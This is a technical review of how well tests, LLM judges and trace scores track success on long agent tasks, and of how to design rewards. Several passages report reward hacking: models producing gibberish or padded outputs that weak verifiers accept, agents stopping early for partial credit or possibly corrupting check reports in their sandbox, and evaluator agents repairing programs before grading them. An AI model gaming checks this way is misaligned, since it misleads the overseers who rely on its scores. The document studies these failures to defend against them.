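| Jain and colleagues | Tests, judge, both | Single bug fixes | Benchmark tests | Both |
| Rahman and colleagues | Three judges | About 30 steps on similar tasks | Benchmark tests | Scout |
| Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues | 21 step-level scores | Single actions within longer episodes | Q-values of a reference agent | Simple prompting |

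Used alone, checking programs did best where they could read the final state directly and someone had found and fixed their mistakes, as in *OpenComputer*. They lost that advantage when a model had written the checks and either the checks or the environment were unreliable. The judge's strength mattered just as much. On bug fixes, older judges roughly tied with model-written tests, while a better judge clearly beat those tests.

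Combining the two probably works because they tend to fail on different episodes. If both made the same mistakes, the combination would add little.

Four of the seven rows use benchmark tests to define success, so a judge that correctly spots a fault those tests miss is marked wrong. METR's maintainers rejected many patches that passed the tests, which suggests that such faults are common.

None of these studies varies task length while comparing all three kinds of signal. Any ranking by length has to combine separate studies, which is weak evidence because so much else differs between them. For example, judges and code were roughly level on the 8.5-step tasks, while programs led a judge by 15 points on the longer desktop tasks. Programs may hold up better as tasks grow, but the result could also be because the code on the short tasks had to handle faulty simulated services, or because the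 desktop programs had been repaired. The bug-fixing results suggest the opposite trend, since a judge beat the tests on traces of tens of thousands of tokens.

The studies also measure length in different units, and their tasks are short compared with the longest that agents now attempt. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a typical run takes 239 rounds of interaction, 9.8 million tokens and almost an hour and a half.

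## How can one measure where a signal stops tracking correctness?

A team can find the limits of its own signals by scoring one set of episodes with each signal, comparing the scores with a more reliable label, and calculating the error rates separately for short and long tasks. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a measure of task length that the agent's behaviour can't change, and divide the tasks into bands.
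2. Find out which episodes really succeeded, using a method that doesn't depend on any of the signals.
3. Score every episode with each signal, and calculate the true-positive rate, false-positive rate and J in each band.
4. Report the length at which J, or precision, drops below a threshold chosen before anyone saw the results.
5. Train an agent on the signal, then measure again on the trained agent's episodes.

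### Choosing a measure of length

Steps are easy to count, but the count depends partly on the agent's behaviour. Suppose the bookkeeping agent gets stuck on an easy task and repeats itself until it reaches a 100-step limit. Sorting episodes by steps puts this failure in the longest band, along with other stuck attempts at easy tasks. Precision will then be low in that band even if task length has no effect on the signal. Rosset and colleagues found that nearly all the AgentRewardBench episodes over the step limit were failures.

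Careful work can also add steps. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's study, agents that succeeded on a bug usually took more steps than agents that failed on it.

Human working time and the size of a reference solution are better measures of task length because both are fixed before the agent starts, though neither is exact. Most of METR's longer tasks have estimated rather than measured times. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which makes tasks look shorter. Using a different kind of average would raise the times by about 25%. Errors of this size matter little if tasks are grouped into wide bands, such as under one hour, one to four hours, and over four hours.

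The size of a solution does not always show how hard it is to find. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's study, the twelve small bugs that no agent fixed needed about as many changed lines (4.75 on average) as 25 others that every agent fixed (3.76).

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, divide task length into work and depth. Work is the number of operations a task needs, which they estimate by counting the lines in the reference solution. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read each result before choosing its next step. Renaming a thousand files takes a lot of work, but a short script can do it in one turn. Repairing a server that shows a new error after each fix takes many turns, even if each fix is one line.

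To estimate the depth of 734 terminal tasks from six existing collections, Huang and colleagues told two models how many turns they had, from 1 to 80, and recorded the smallest limit at which either model passed each task. Of the automatically generated tasks that a model could solve, 94% needed three turns or fewer, so a team that used such tasks as its "long" band would learn little about long episodes.

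Depth predicted difficulty even after accounting for work, while the ordinary turn count didn't. But the depth estimate depends on the reference models used. A task that neither model passes has no estimate, so the hardest tasks will often lack one. A team using this measure should keep the same reference models throughout and exclude the agent it is testing from them.

### Finding out which episodes succeeded

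The true label has to come from a source independent of the signals being measured. If the team checks its test suite against a second suite by the same author, any case the author forgot will be missing from both. *SpecBench*'s held-out tests could expose errors because they covered combinations of features that the visible tests left out. For most tasks, the best label comes from people who use the finished product and read the trace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of the runs it studied, the trace contradicted the agent's mistake before any symptom appeared.

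Reviewers should label each episode before they see any signal's verdict, since a confident explanation can change their minds. Two people should label some of the episodes independently, because even rare labelling errors can make a signal seem to get worse on longer tasks when it doesn't. Suppose a signal accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures at every length, and reviewers mistake 2% of failures for successes. If successes are rarer on longer tasks, mislabelled failures make up more of the labelled successes, so the signal appears to accept a smaller share of successes as length grows.

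| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real successes | 500 | 50 |
| Failures labelled as successes | 10 | 19 |
| Measured true-positive rate | 88% | 67% |

The signal is equally good in both columns, but on long tasks more than a quarter of the labelled "successes" are really failures, so the signal is correct when it rejects them. METR describes a similar problem with short tasks. It says that measuring the task length at which an agent is 99% reliable would take about 300 very different tasks in each band and a labelling error rate far below 1%.

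A team also needs step labels if its trace-based signal is meant to identify the step that went wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) gets these labels by restarting the agent from different points in a failed episode and measuring how often it still succeeds. The decisive step is the one where this success rate falls. Across 47 failed episodes of 40 to 100 steps, it came a median of 28% of the way through. This method requires many extra runs and a way to judge whether each one succeeded.

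### An example with three signals and three bands

Suppose a team collects 200 episodes in each of three bands of human working time. It compares a test suite, a judge, and a trace-based score with a fixed cut-off. All the numbers below are invented.

| Band | Signal | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | J (95% margin) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | Tests | 92 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 0.84 (±0.08) | 92% |
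| | Judge | 85 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.70 (±0.10) | 85% |
| | Trace score | 85 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.65 (±0.11) | 81% |
| 1 to 4 hours | Tests | 34 of 40 | 24 of 160 | 0.70 (±0.12) | 59% |
| | Judge | 32 of 40 | 24 of 160 | 0.65 (±0.14) | 57% |
| | Trace score | 26 of 40 | 56 of 160 | 0.30 (±0.17) | 32% |
| Over 4 hours | Tests | 7 of 10 | 57 of 190 | 0.40 (±0.29) | 11% |
| | Judge | 8 of 10 | 38 of 190 | 0.60 (±0.25) | 17% |
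| | Trace score | 6 of 10 | 76 of 190 | 0.20 (±0.31) | 7% |

With S successes and F failures in a band, the margin is

1.96 × √(TPR(1 − TPR)/S + FPR(1 − FPR)/F)

At a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, the formula gives a margin of ±0.11 with 100 successes and 100 failures. With 10 successes, the margin is ±0.26, and adding failures barely reduces it. The formula is also rough for such small numbers. For 8 true positives in 10 successes, an exact method gives a range of 44% to 97% for the true-positive rate.

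Suppose the team had set a minimum J of 0.5. The trace score is above the minimum on tasks under an hour and below it on tasks of one to four hours, and neither margin of error includes 0.5, so its limit is around an hour. The tests and the judge both meet the minimum on tasks of up to four hours. On longer tasks, their margins of error include 0.5, so the team can't tell whether either signal still meets it.

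The judge seems better than the tests on the longest tasks, but it accepted only one more success than the tests did. The difference in false positives is much better measured because it comes from 190 failures, of which the tests accepted 30% and the judge accepted 20%.

Precision, the share of rewarded episodes that are correct, is a clearer measure. If the team wants it to be at least 50%, all three signals fall short on the longest tasks. Even the judge's precision is only 17% (margin about 9% to 31%). Precision is low mostly because agents succeed on just 5% of these tasks, so a better agent would raise it without any change to the signal.

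To get 100 successes at a 5% success rate, the team would need 2,000 episodes. At *SWE-Marathon*'s average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt, those episodes would use about 54 billion tokens, before any human review.

Analyses often treat repeated attempts at one task, or tasks from one project, as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. A single unfair test, for example, can reject all ten attempts at a task. It is safer to calculate margins of error by resampling whole tasks, or whole projects if several tasks come from each. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, eight equally good systems worked on ten tasks from each of 40 code projects. Treating the tasks as independent produced a false difference 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% for an analysis by project.

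The other shortcut is to keep adding labels until the result looks decisive. In another simulation by the same group, ordinary 95% intervals were recalculated after every episode, and all of a run's intervals contained the true value in only 53.5% of runs. The team can avoid this by fixing the number of labels in advance or by using a method designed for repeated checking. Ameur and colleagues provide such a method, though it gives wider intervals.

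### Separating length from difficulty

The table would show where each signal becomes unreliable, but not why, because long tasks differ from short ones in many ways. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that models find the critical error less often in longer episodes. It also reports that failed episodes contain 7.6 errors on average, only one of them critical, and that longer episodes contain more. The extra errors could confuse a judge even if it had no trouble reading a long text. *TrajAudit* (2026) found no such decline for its own method, which located the decisive error in 46.7% of episodes with 53 to 70 steps and 55.0% of longer ones. The whole data set has only 102 episodes, so the small rise means little, and natural comparisons like these are weak evidence about the effect of length.

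An experiment can instead change one thing about an episode and keep everything else the same.

#### Adding one fault to a correct run

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk where a scripted agent always handles refund requests correctly, in six steps. A program then changes one step, for example by skipping the eligibility check before a refund, and replays the run so that the tool outputs match. This gives pairs of runs that differ by a single known fault. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones.

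One judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge couldn't detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. Reporting only this detection rate would have made the judge appear able to detect them.

The judge's flags depended on the type of request. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of 50 correct runs in which the agent passed an ineligible request to a human. Some faults, such as refunding the wrong amount, can occur only when a refund is due, so they appeared in the cases that the judge tended to flag anyway.

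Mohammadi corrects for this with "paired discrimination", the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on the correct runs they came from. It was exactly zero for all four kinds of fault. If flagging a run means rejecting it, paired discrimination is Youden's J measured on matched pairs. SAURON's results on its pairs of clean and faulty episodes give a J of 0.95.

When the same 14-billion-parameter model saw every step and had to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. A smaller model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it had a 99% detection rate but could not tell good runs from bad.

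The judge raised no false alarms in 100 runs, which is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of real runs were faulty, as few as 55% of its flags could be correct. The judge also did poorly when the agent added a false promise to its reply. It always caught one of the four promises used, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts.

Added faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. When a model ran the support desk itself, a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of 60 episodes, all of them cases where the agent had stopped too early. A judge that checked each step caught 6 of these 13, but 44 of 50 early stops that the program had added.

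The same idea works for test suites, where the faulty version can be the reference solution with one essential step removed. When Huang and colleagues generate tasks, they ask for tests that fail whenever that step is missing.

#### Moving the fault and padding the run

Mohammadi's runs have only six steps, too few to measure an effect of length. A team could measure one by putting the same fault near the start, middle and end of a correct 200-step run. If the judge finds it less often in some positions, difficulty can't be the reason, because the task and the fault are the same. The fault should be one that later steps don't depend on, such as a wrong number in a file the agent never reads again. Otherwise an early fault would change more of the run than a late one. Early positions matter most because the decisive step came early in the restarted episodes.

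The team could also make the run longer by adding harmless steps. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines nine ways to alter a correct trace, such as changing an argument, swapping one tool for another, inserting a call to a nonexistent tool, or cutting the run off halfway. One of the nine repeats steps at the end without adding anything useful. If a judge scores this padded version higher than the original, it is rewarding length.

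KC's measurements so far cover only short texts, with one 7-billion-parameter judge. In 40 comparisons per language, the judge preferred an answer padded with repeated sentences 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi. These results don't show how judges respond to padded traces.

A team can test whether length hides evidence by padding both members of each pair. Suppose a judge flags 85% of faulty runs and 5% of correct ones at their original length, but 75% and 15% after padding. Its J has dropped from 0.80 to 0.60, although the task and the fault are the same.

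The padding should look like real work. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) had models process many items in one prompt. When filler more than doubled the length of the text but the number of items stayed fixed, success rates stayed about the same. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that irrelevant information barely affected most of the safety judges it tested. But a model can easily ignore filler about the sky being blue, especially when a label marks it as irrelevant, as in the first study. An agent's trace contains more convincing distractions, such as an old version of the same file or a test that passed before the agent broke something.

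The stable results also suggest testing the number of requirements separately. The team could keep the trace length constant and ask the judge to check 5, 20 or 80 criteria. If J falls with the number of criteria but not with padding, shortening the trace won't help.

### Why one agent's error rates may not apply to another

Once a team has measured a judge's error rates, it may want to use them to correct the judge's results for other agents. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction. If θ is an agent's true success rate, the share of episodes that the judge accepts is

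p = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − FPR) / J

For example, suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. If it accepts 42% of an agent's episodes, the corrected success rate is (0.42 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 40%.

Dividing by J also magnifies errors. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that the standard error grows in proportion to 1/J, so a J of 0.44 more than doubles it. A team could choose its minimum J by deciding how much extra uncertainty it can accept.

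The correction works well when only the success rate changes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) simulated this case, giving the labelled episodes a different success rate from the episodes under test. *Causal Judge Evaluation* checked the same property and found an average bias below 0.007. But the correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every agent, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes.

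That assumption can fail. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, describes a verifier that works without a reference answer. Its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model producing the answers became stronger. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

#### The size of the bias

Ameur and colleagues prove how large the resulting error is. They assume that the judge doesn't favour any agent, so two episodes with the same characteristics and the same true result are equally likely to be accepted. The error rates can still differ between agents because the agents produce different kinds of episodes. If TPR₀, FPR₀ and J₀ come from the labelled episodes, and TPRₐ and FPRₐ are the judge's real error rates for agent a, then with enough data the corrected success rate is wrong by

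bias = (θ × (TPRₐ − TPR₀) + (1 − θ) × (FPRₐ − FPR₀)) / J₀

The first term is the effect of accepting more or fewer of the agent's successes than expected, and the second is the same effect for its failures. Substituting the agent's real acceptance rate into the correction above and subtracting θ gives the formula.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes in short episodes and 50% in long ones. A team measured the judge's error rates on agent A, whose successes are all short, but three-quarters of agent B's successes are long.

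| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 50% |
| Judge's true-positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Episodes accepted | 42% | 35% |
| Corrected success rate | 40% | 31% |

For agent B, the formula gives 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.90) / 0.80, or about −19 percentage points. The better agent is ranked below the worse one. In general, two agents swap ranks when the difference between their biases favours the worse agent by more than the true difference in their success rates.

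In a simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that the correction was wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points and never produced the right ranking in 250 repetitions. They also quote, but didn't rerun, an analysis of real episodes from AgentRewardBench. That analysis calibrated judges on some agents and applied the correction to another, and it reported biases from −18.6 to +9.7 points.

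Separate error rates for each length band would fix the example above, because the judge's error rates there depend only on length. Real error rates may also depend on task type and how the agent uses tools, and each extra characteristic multiplies the number of groups that need labels. In a simulation with 48 groups, 600 labels covered only 21% of the new agent's episodes. Even with 4,800 labels, the average error was 7.7 points.

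#### Checking a random sample

Ameur and colleagues recommend having people label a random sample of each new agent's episodes. Their estimate combines these labels with predictions for all the episodes:

estimated success rate = (1/n) × Σ (mᵢ + (Rᵢ/φᵢ) × (Yᵢ − mᵢ))

Here mᵢ is the predicted chance that episode i succeeded, based on the judge's verdict and the episode's features. Rᵢ is 1 if a person checked the episode and 0 if not, and φᵢ is the probability the team set for checking it. Yᵢ is the person's label, 1 or 0.

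Suppose a new agent completes 100 episodes and the judge accepts 50 of them. Based on earlier agents, the team predicts that 80% of accepted episodes and 10% of rejected ones succeeded, which gives an average prediction of 45%. Each episode has a 20% chance of being checked by a human, and the random draw picks 10 accepted and 10 rejected episodes.

| | Checked | Successes predicted | Successes found | Difference |
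|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 10 | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Rejected | 10 | 1 | 4 | +3 |

The total difference is +1. Each checked episode stands for five, so the correction adds 5 successes per 100 episodes and raises the estimate from 45% to 50%. With 20 checks, the margin of error is about ±24 points, so a real audit would need more checks.

Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. When an episode with a 20% chance of being checked is selected, its correction counts five times, so the corrections cancel the prediction errors on average across possible samples. This requires correct human labels. The team must also choose episodes at random with known probabilities, give every episode some chance of selection, and never use an episode's own label to make its prediction.

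In the 48-group simulation, checking 12% of the new agent's episodes kept the average error at about 2 points. In the four-agent simulation, random checks kept the largest bias below 0.3 points. Checking uncertain episodes more often helps, but the gain can be small. In one simulation, giving every episode the same chance of being checked produced a variance only 7.7% higher than the best possible plan. Ameur and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real agents with live judges.

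A team can also use the same sample to estimate error rates for each length band, if it weights each label by 1/φᵢ, where φᵢ is the probability that episode i was selected for labeling. It could then check more of the long episodes, where successes are rare, without biasing the overall result.

### Measuring again after training

A signal's error rates measured before training may not hold afterwards, because training makes any shortcut that the signal rewards more common. A sample of the agent's work from before training may contain too few of these shortcuts to measure.

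In a mathematics experiment in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), researchers used a small verifying model, which had done well on a fixed set of answers, to reward another model during training. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training problems and compared the verifier's rewards with those from a stronger model. The rewards agreed until about the 450th update, then diverged sharply. The model in training had learned to produce outputs that the verifier accepted, such as a single symbol like an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish.

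Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a more sensitive measure for judges that score answers against a list of criteria. Every 25 updates, they took only the criteria that the judge had just started to accept and counted how many a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
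|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, but that figure was a poor guide to how many later gains would be false. The panel can also make mistakes, and itAssessed single answers rather than agent episodes. Still, a team training agents could use the same method by reviewing the tasks whose verdict changed from "reject" to "accept" since the last checkpoint.

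*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) checked test suites both before and after training. It sampled solutions to short Python problems from the untrained model and flagged those that passed the basic tests but failed additional ones. It then trained five models with each set of tests and graded all of them with the additional tests on unseen problems. Comparing the trained models shows how much harm the weaker suite causes, which a count of its false positives can't show.

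Before training, a team can also write bad outputs on purpose to look for likely exploits. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task where a program can calculate the exact quality of every answer. The model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that decided it. One flawed verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so it couldn't penalise an answer for also naming irrelevant ones.

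Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues gave this verifier pairs of explanations they had written, including some that named nearly every feature. It ranked the worse explanation higher 21% of the time. This result pointed to the exploit that appeared in training, where the model began naming about eight features when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When the exact score was used as the reward instead, the true score rose to 0.871.

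In repeated experiments, the check before training predicted the kind of failure but didn't reliably predict how much damage it would do. The check also depended on somebody thinking of padded explanations in advance. An agent task that takes hours has many more possible exploits to anticipate, so a team would still have to measure the trained agent.

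## How should rewards for long tasks be designed?

A team that knows its signals' error rates can work out how combining the signals would change those rates. Suppose a test suite accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures, while a judge accepts 80% of successes and 20% of failures. Each has a J of 0.60. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both to accept gives a true-positive rate of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and a false-positive rate of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If either one is enough, an episode goes unrewarded only when both reject it, so the true-positive rate is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98 and the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

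The table below gives precision at a success rate of 7.7%, as in the earlier 50-step example. The last two columns use the equation from Rad and colleagues, in which learning speed is proportional to J/σ, with the speed for tests alone set to 1.

| Reward given when | J | Precision at 7.7% success | Learning speed at 7.7% success | Learning speed at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests accept | 0.60 | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
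| Judge accepts | 0.60 | 25% | 1.10 | 0.84 |
| Both accept | 0.66 | 50% | 1.67 | 0.85 |
| Either accepts | 0.54 | 16% | 0.86 | 1.26 |

Requiring both checks to pass works best when successes are rare and false positives do the most harm. Accepting a pass from either check speeds up learning once the agent nearly always succeeds. A team could start with the strict rule and relax it as the agent improves, though a looser rule makes shortcuts easier.

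The strict rule rejects 28% of successes. With 16 attempts per group and a 7.7% success rate, the chance that a group contains at least one rewarded success falls from 68% with tests alone to 60%.

For pass-or-fail scores, requiring both to pass is the same as taking the lower score. Desai and colleagues use this rule for some *SWE-Marathon* tasks with a user interface.

A judge also adds to the cost of training. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports a judge cost of about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 short episodes in the simulated shops and travel sites described earlier. SAURON, the judge that checks its evidence, cost about $3 per episode of some 50 events, so a training step with 1,024 such episodes would cost about $3,000 to judge.

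### When both signals make the same mistake

The gain from requiring both signals to accept depends on the two making mistakes independently. Suppose 10% of failed exports break on commas in customer names, and neither the tests nor the judge's rubric covers commas. Both signals accept all of these failures. If their overall error rates are unchanged, the tests accept 22% of the other failures and the judge accepts 11%. Requiring both then accepts 10% + 90% × 22% × 11% = 12.2% of failures, about twice the 6% expected if their mistakes were independent. J drops to 0.60, no better than either signal alone, and precision drops from 50% to 33%.

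In the worst case, every failure that the judge accepts also passes the tests. J is then 0.52 and precision is 23%, slightly below the precision of the judge alone. A team with labelled episodes doesn't need to assume independence, since it can count how many failures both signals accept.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how many wrong answers remain when an answer must pass several verifiers. In one example, half the answers are correct and each verifier accepts 30% of the wrong ones. If the verifiers' errors were independent, 8.3% of the answers that passed two verifiers would be wrong, as would about six in a million of those that passed ten. With a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on wrong answers, the figures are 13.3% and 1.8%. The wrong answers that pass the first few verifiers are mostly ones that similar verifiers also tend to accept,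 so each added verifier rejects a smaller share of them.

A blind spot that all the verifiers share also puts a ceiling on precision. If s is the success rate and b is the share of failures that every verifier accepts, precision can't exceed

s / (s + (1 − s) × b)

If 7.7% of attempts succeed and all verifiers miss the same 10% of failures, precision (the share of accepted work that is correct) can't exceed about 45%, however many verifiers the team adds. This assumes the verifiers accept all correct work. If they reject some of it, adding verifiers can eventually lower precision, because they may reject the remaining correct work faster than the remaining failures.

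Han recommends verifiers that use a different kind of model or different evidence. Changing the model may not be enough, since Han cites a test in which nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. In a simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), requiring four verifiers with separate blind spots to agree reduced the blind-spot rate from 0.76 to 0.40 but took four calls per item. The expected rate from the blind spots alone was about 0.24, but the verifiers also made occasional mistakes elsewhere.

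Tests and judges use different evidence, but a team can lose this advantage if it trains the judge on test results, as Shum and colleagues did, or uses the same model to write the tests and judge the work.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that one verifier's errors tended to occur together in attempts at the same task. A vote among several verifiers wouldn't fix this. Differences in task difficulty may explain some of the pattern.

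### Should the judge count when the tests fail?

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends that the judge's score count only if the program check passes. It also advises developers to use the program check for any rule that a program can enforce exactly. Otherwise, the agent can earn partial credit from the judge for work with a fatal error.

Shum and colleagues instead added the judge's score to the test result, which ranks failed attempts and lets the agent learn even from groups where every attempt fails. But in those groups, the tests can't correct the judge's mistakes. The stricter rule is safer with a weak judge, while the sum makes sense if the judge can rank failures accurately. Neither method corrects for tests that reject correct work, which is a reason to let the judge read the test results and make the final decision when the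 tests are unreliable.

### Rewarding part of a long task

Another way to deal with rare successes is to reward progress towards one. Yang, Shi and colleagues at Tencent did this for terminal tasks, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, describe. The verifier for each task reports every check separately, and the reward is

reward = number of checks passed / 20

Yang and colleagues divided the number of checks an attempt passed by 20 on every task, so passing 10 of 20 checks earned 0.5 and passing 2 of 4 earned 0.1. They used a fixed divisor because they had designed the tasks so that each check represents roughly the same amount of work. Rewarding the share of checks passed would have given both attempts 0.5. They ran one attempt per task in each round and trained with PPO.

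Training raised the model's success rate on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4% to 64.0%. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, which awards partial credit, its score rose from 23.6 to 27.9. An earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward improved only from 43.8% to 47.2%, but it used different tasks and a different starting model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the two rewards with everything else held constant.

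Two other results suggest caution about how much partial credit can help. With the same reward and tasks, GRPO was at 51.7% after both 10 and 20 updates, while the PPO run had reached 56.2% after 10. Most of the improvement came on medium-difficulty tasks, where success rose from 58% to 78%, compared with a rise from 30% to 33% on the hardest group.

#### Checkpoints saved along the way

Few tasks come with a list of separate checks. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, generate the checks together with the tasks:

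1. A "proposer" model explores an environment, such as a set of simulated apps, and decides on a task.
2. It carries out the task itself. Each time it finishes a sub-goal, the system saves the state of the environment.
3. A "solver" model attempts the same task from the same starting point, without seeing the saved states.
4. The solver earns 1 if its final state matches the proposer's. Otherwise it earns the share of saved sub-goal states that it reached at any point.

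Rewarding sub-goals helps if failed attempts reach different numbers of them. Suppose 50% of failures reach no sub-goal, 30% reach one and 20% reach two. The chance that eight failures all earn the same reward is then 0.5⁸ + 0.3⁸ + 0.2⁸, or about 0.4%, so GRPO almost always has differences in reward to learn from. If 99% of failures reach no sub-goal, the chance is about 92%. The first sub-goals therefore have to be easy enough for the agent to reach regularly.

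Adding sub-goals raised success by 18.6 percentage points on household tasks, 18.2 on science tasks and 13.8 on tasks in the simulated apps. In the apps, the share of attempts with zero reward fell to about 22% with sub-goals, compared with 39% without them, and the benefit was largest on the most complex tasks. But the sub-goals changed both the reward and the tasks that the proposer invented, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in reward.

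#### Fixed rules for intermediate work

*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* rewards pieces of intermediate work that a fixed rule can check, such as a quotation that should appear in a source or a sum that should add up. The reward for a whole episode is

reward = w × outcome + (1 − w) × process

Both scores range from 0 to 1. For the first 50 updates, training uses only the outcome. After that, it draws a random w between 0 and 1 for each group of attempts.

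On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 57.7% after training on outcomes alone and 60.2% with the process score added. It scored 58.3% when a judging model supplied the process score. In a separate test that checked intermediate evidence against the known supporting facts, the model trained on the process score alone scored 47.3%, barely above the untrained model's 46.8%. The process score helped only when added to the outcome. These episodes were short, so the gains may not carry over to work that takes hours.

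### Stopping agents from collecting partial credit

An agent may learn to earn partial credit without finishing. Suppose the agent has passed 18 of the export task's 20 checks. It could stop, or attempt a repair that has a 50% chance of completing the task and a 50% chance of breaking six of the working checks. Under T1's formula, stopping earns 0.9 and the repair earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 on average, so training would favour stopping. A bonus of 2 for finishing would raise the repair's average to 1.8, above the 0.9 for stopping.

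T1 has no such bonus. Yang and colleagues relied mainly on choosing tasks that are hard to exploit. A model audited the tasks and rejected those with hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts or checks too weak to confirm the goal. They also kept the divisor fixed, so that one unusual attempt couldn't change the rewards of others. Finally, they watched for episodes that grew longer without limit, as had happened in experiments with a smaller model. In the main run, the average number of tool calls per attempt doubled to about 21 and levelled off.

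Despite these safeguards, the checks run inside a sandbox that the agent controls, and nothing detects tampering. A solved task earns 1 if the report on individual checks is missing. With the report intact, a solved task with four checks, the median number, would earn only 0.2, so an agent that learned to corrupt the report could earn five times as much.

*Explorer-Zero*'s formula also has a gap. An attempt that reaches every sub-goal but ends in the wrong state earns 1, the same as a success, even if the agent later undid some of its work. Capping partial credit below 1 would fix this. An earlier version of the T1 reward gave unfinished work at most 0.4.

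Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, built stronger protection into the reward itself. Their agent writes a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification, and a proof checker reports which of the required facts remain unproved. They count the required facts before the episode starts, so the agent can't improve its score by setting itself easy ones. The score is the weighted share of facts proved, with these adjustments:

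| Attempt | Adjustment | Possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | +2 | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | none | 0 to 1 |
| Specification altered | −1 | −1 to 0 |
| Something assumed that needed proof | −3 | −2 or less |

An agent that never submits gets −1.5, which is worse than any honest attempt. On a set of textbook algorithms and small libraries, this reward raised the share of programs proved correct from 66.1% to 93.5%, while a pass-or-fail reward with otherwise identical settings reached 71.0%. This is much better evidence for partial credit than T1's, though the programs are small.

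A developer can also try to design partial credit so that it doesn't change which behaviour is best. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) rewards each part of a solution for the progress it makes along a reference solution. If the model reaches a later point by another route, it still gets credit for the points it skipped. The best policy is then the same as if only the final answer were rewarded.

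This assumes that progress is never lost, which is reasonable for a mathematical proof, where a lemma stays proved. But an agent can break something that worked before, as it did at step 22 of the export episode. The guarantee is also about the best possible policy, so we can conclude little from it about an agent that is still far from that policy.

The strictest safeguard is to reward intermediate work only when the final result is correct. *OpenReward* (2025) trains judges to look up evidence and applies this rule to their tool use. The judges searched too much without the rule and too little when only the outcome was rewarded. But the rule gives no reward when every attempt fails, which is when partial credit would help most. For long tasks, a completion bonus and a penalty for tampering are usually a better compromise.

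### Tasks that no test suite can cover

A description of a whole program leaves many design decisions open, so tests written in advance may not fit the finished program. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen team, describes an evaluating agent that instead turns the description into a checklist, inspects the finished code over several rounds, and writes and runs its own tests. The agent then gives the program an overall score, and a score of 8 or more means it is good enough.

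The team compared these scores with the original projects' test suites on 104 tasks, with up to four attempts at each. Early versions of the evaluator often read the code without running it. Some repaired the program before grading it or excused its failures. After the team added instructions against these behaviors, the evaluator picked the attempt with the best test score 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%. Adding more detailed rules then lowered this to 59.6%.

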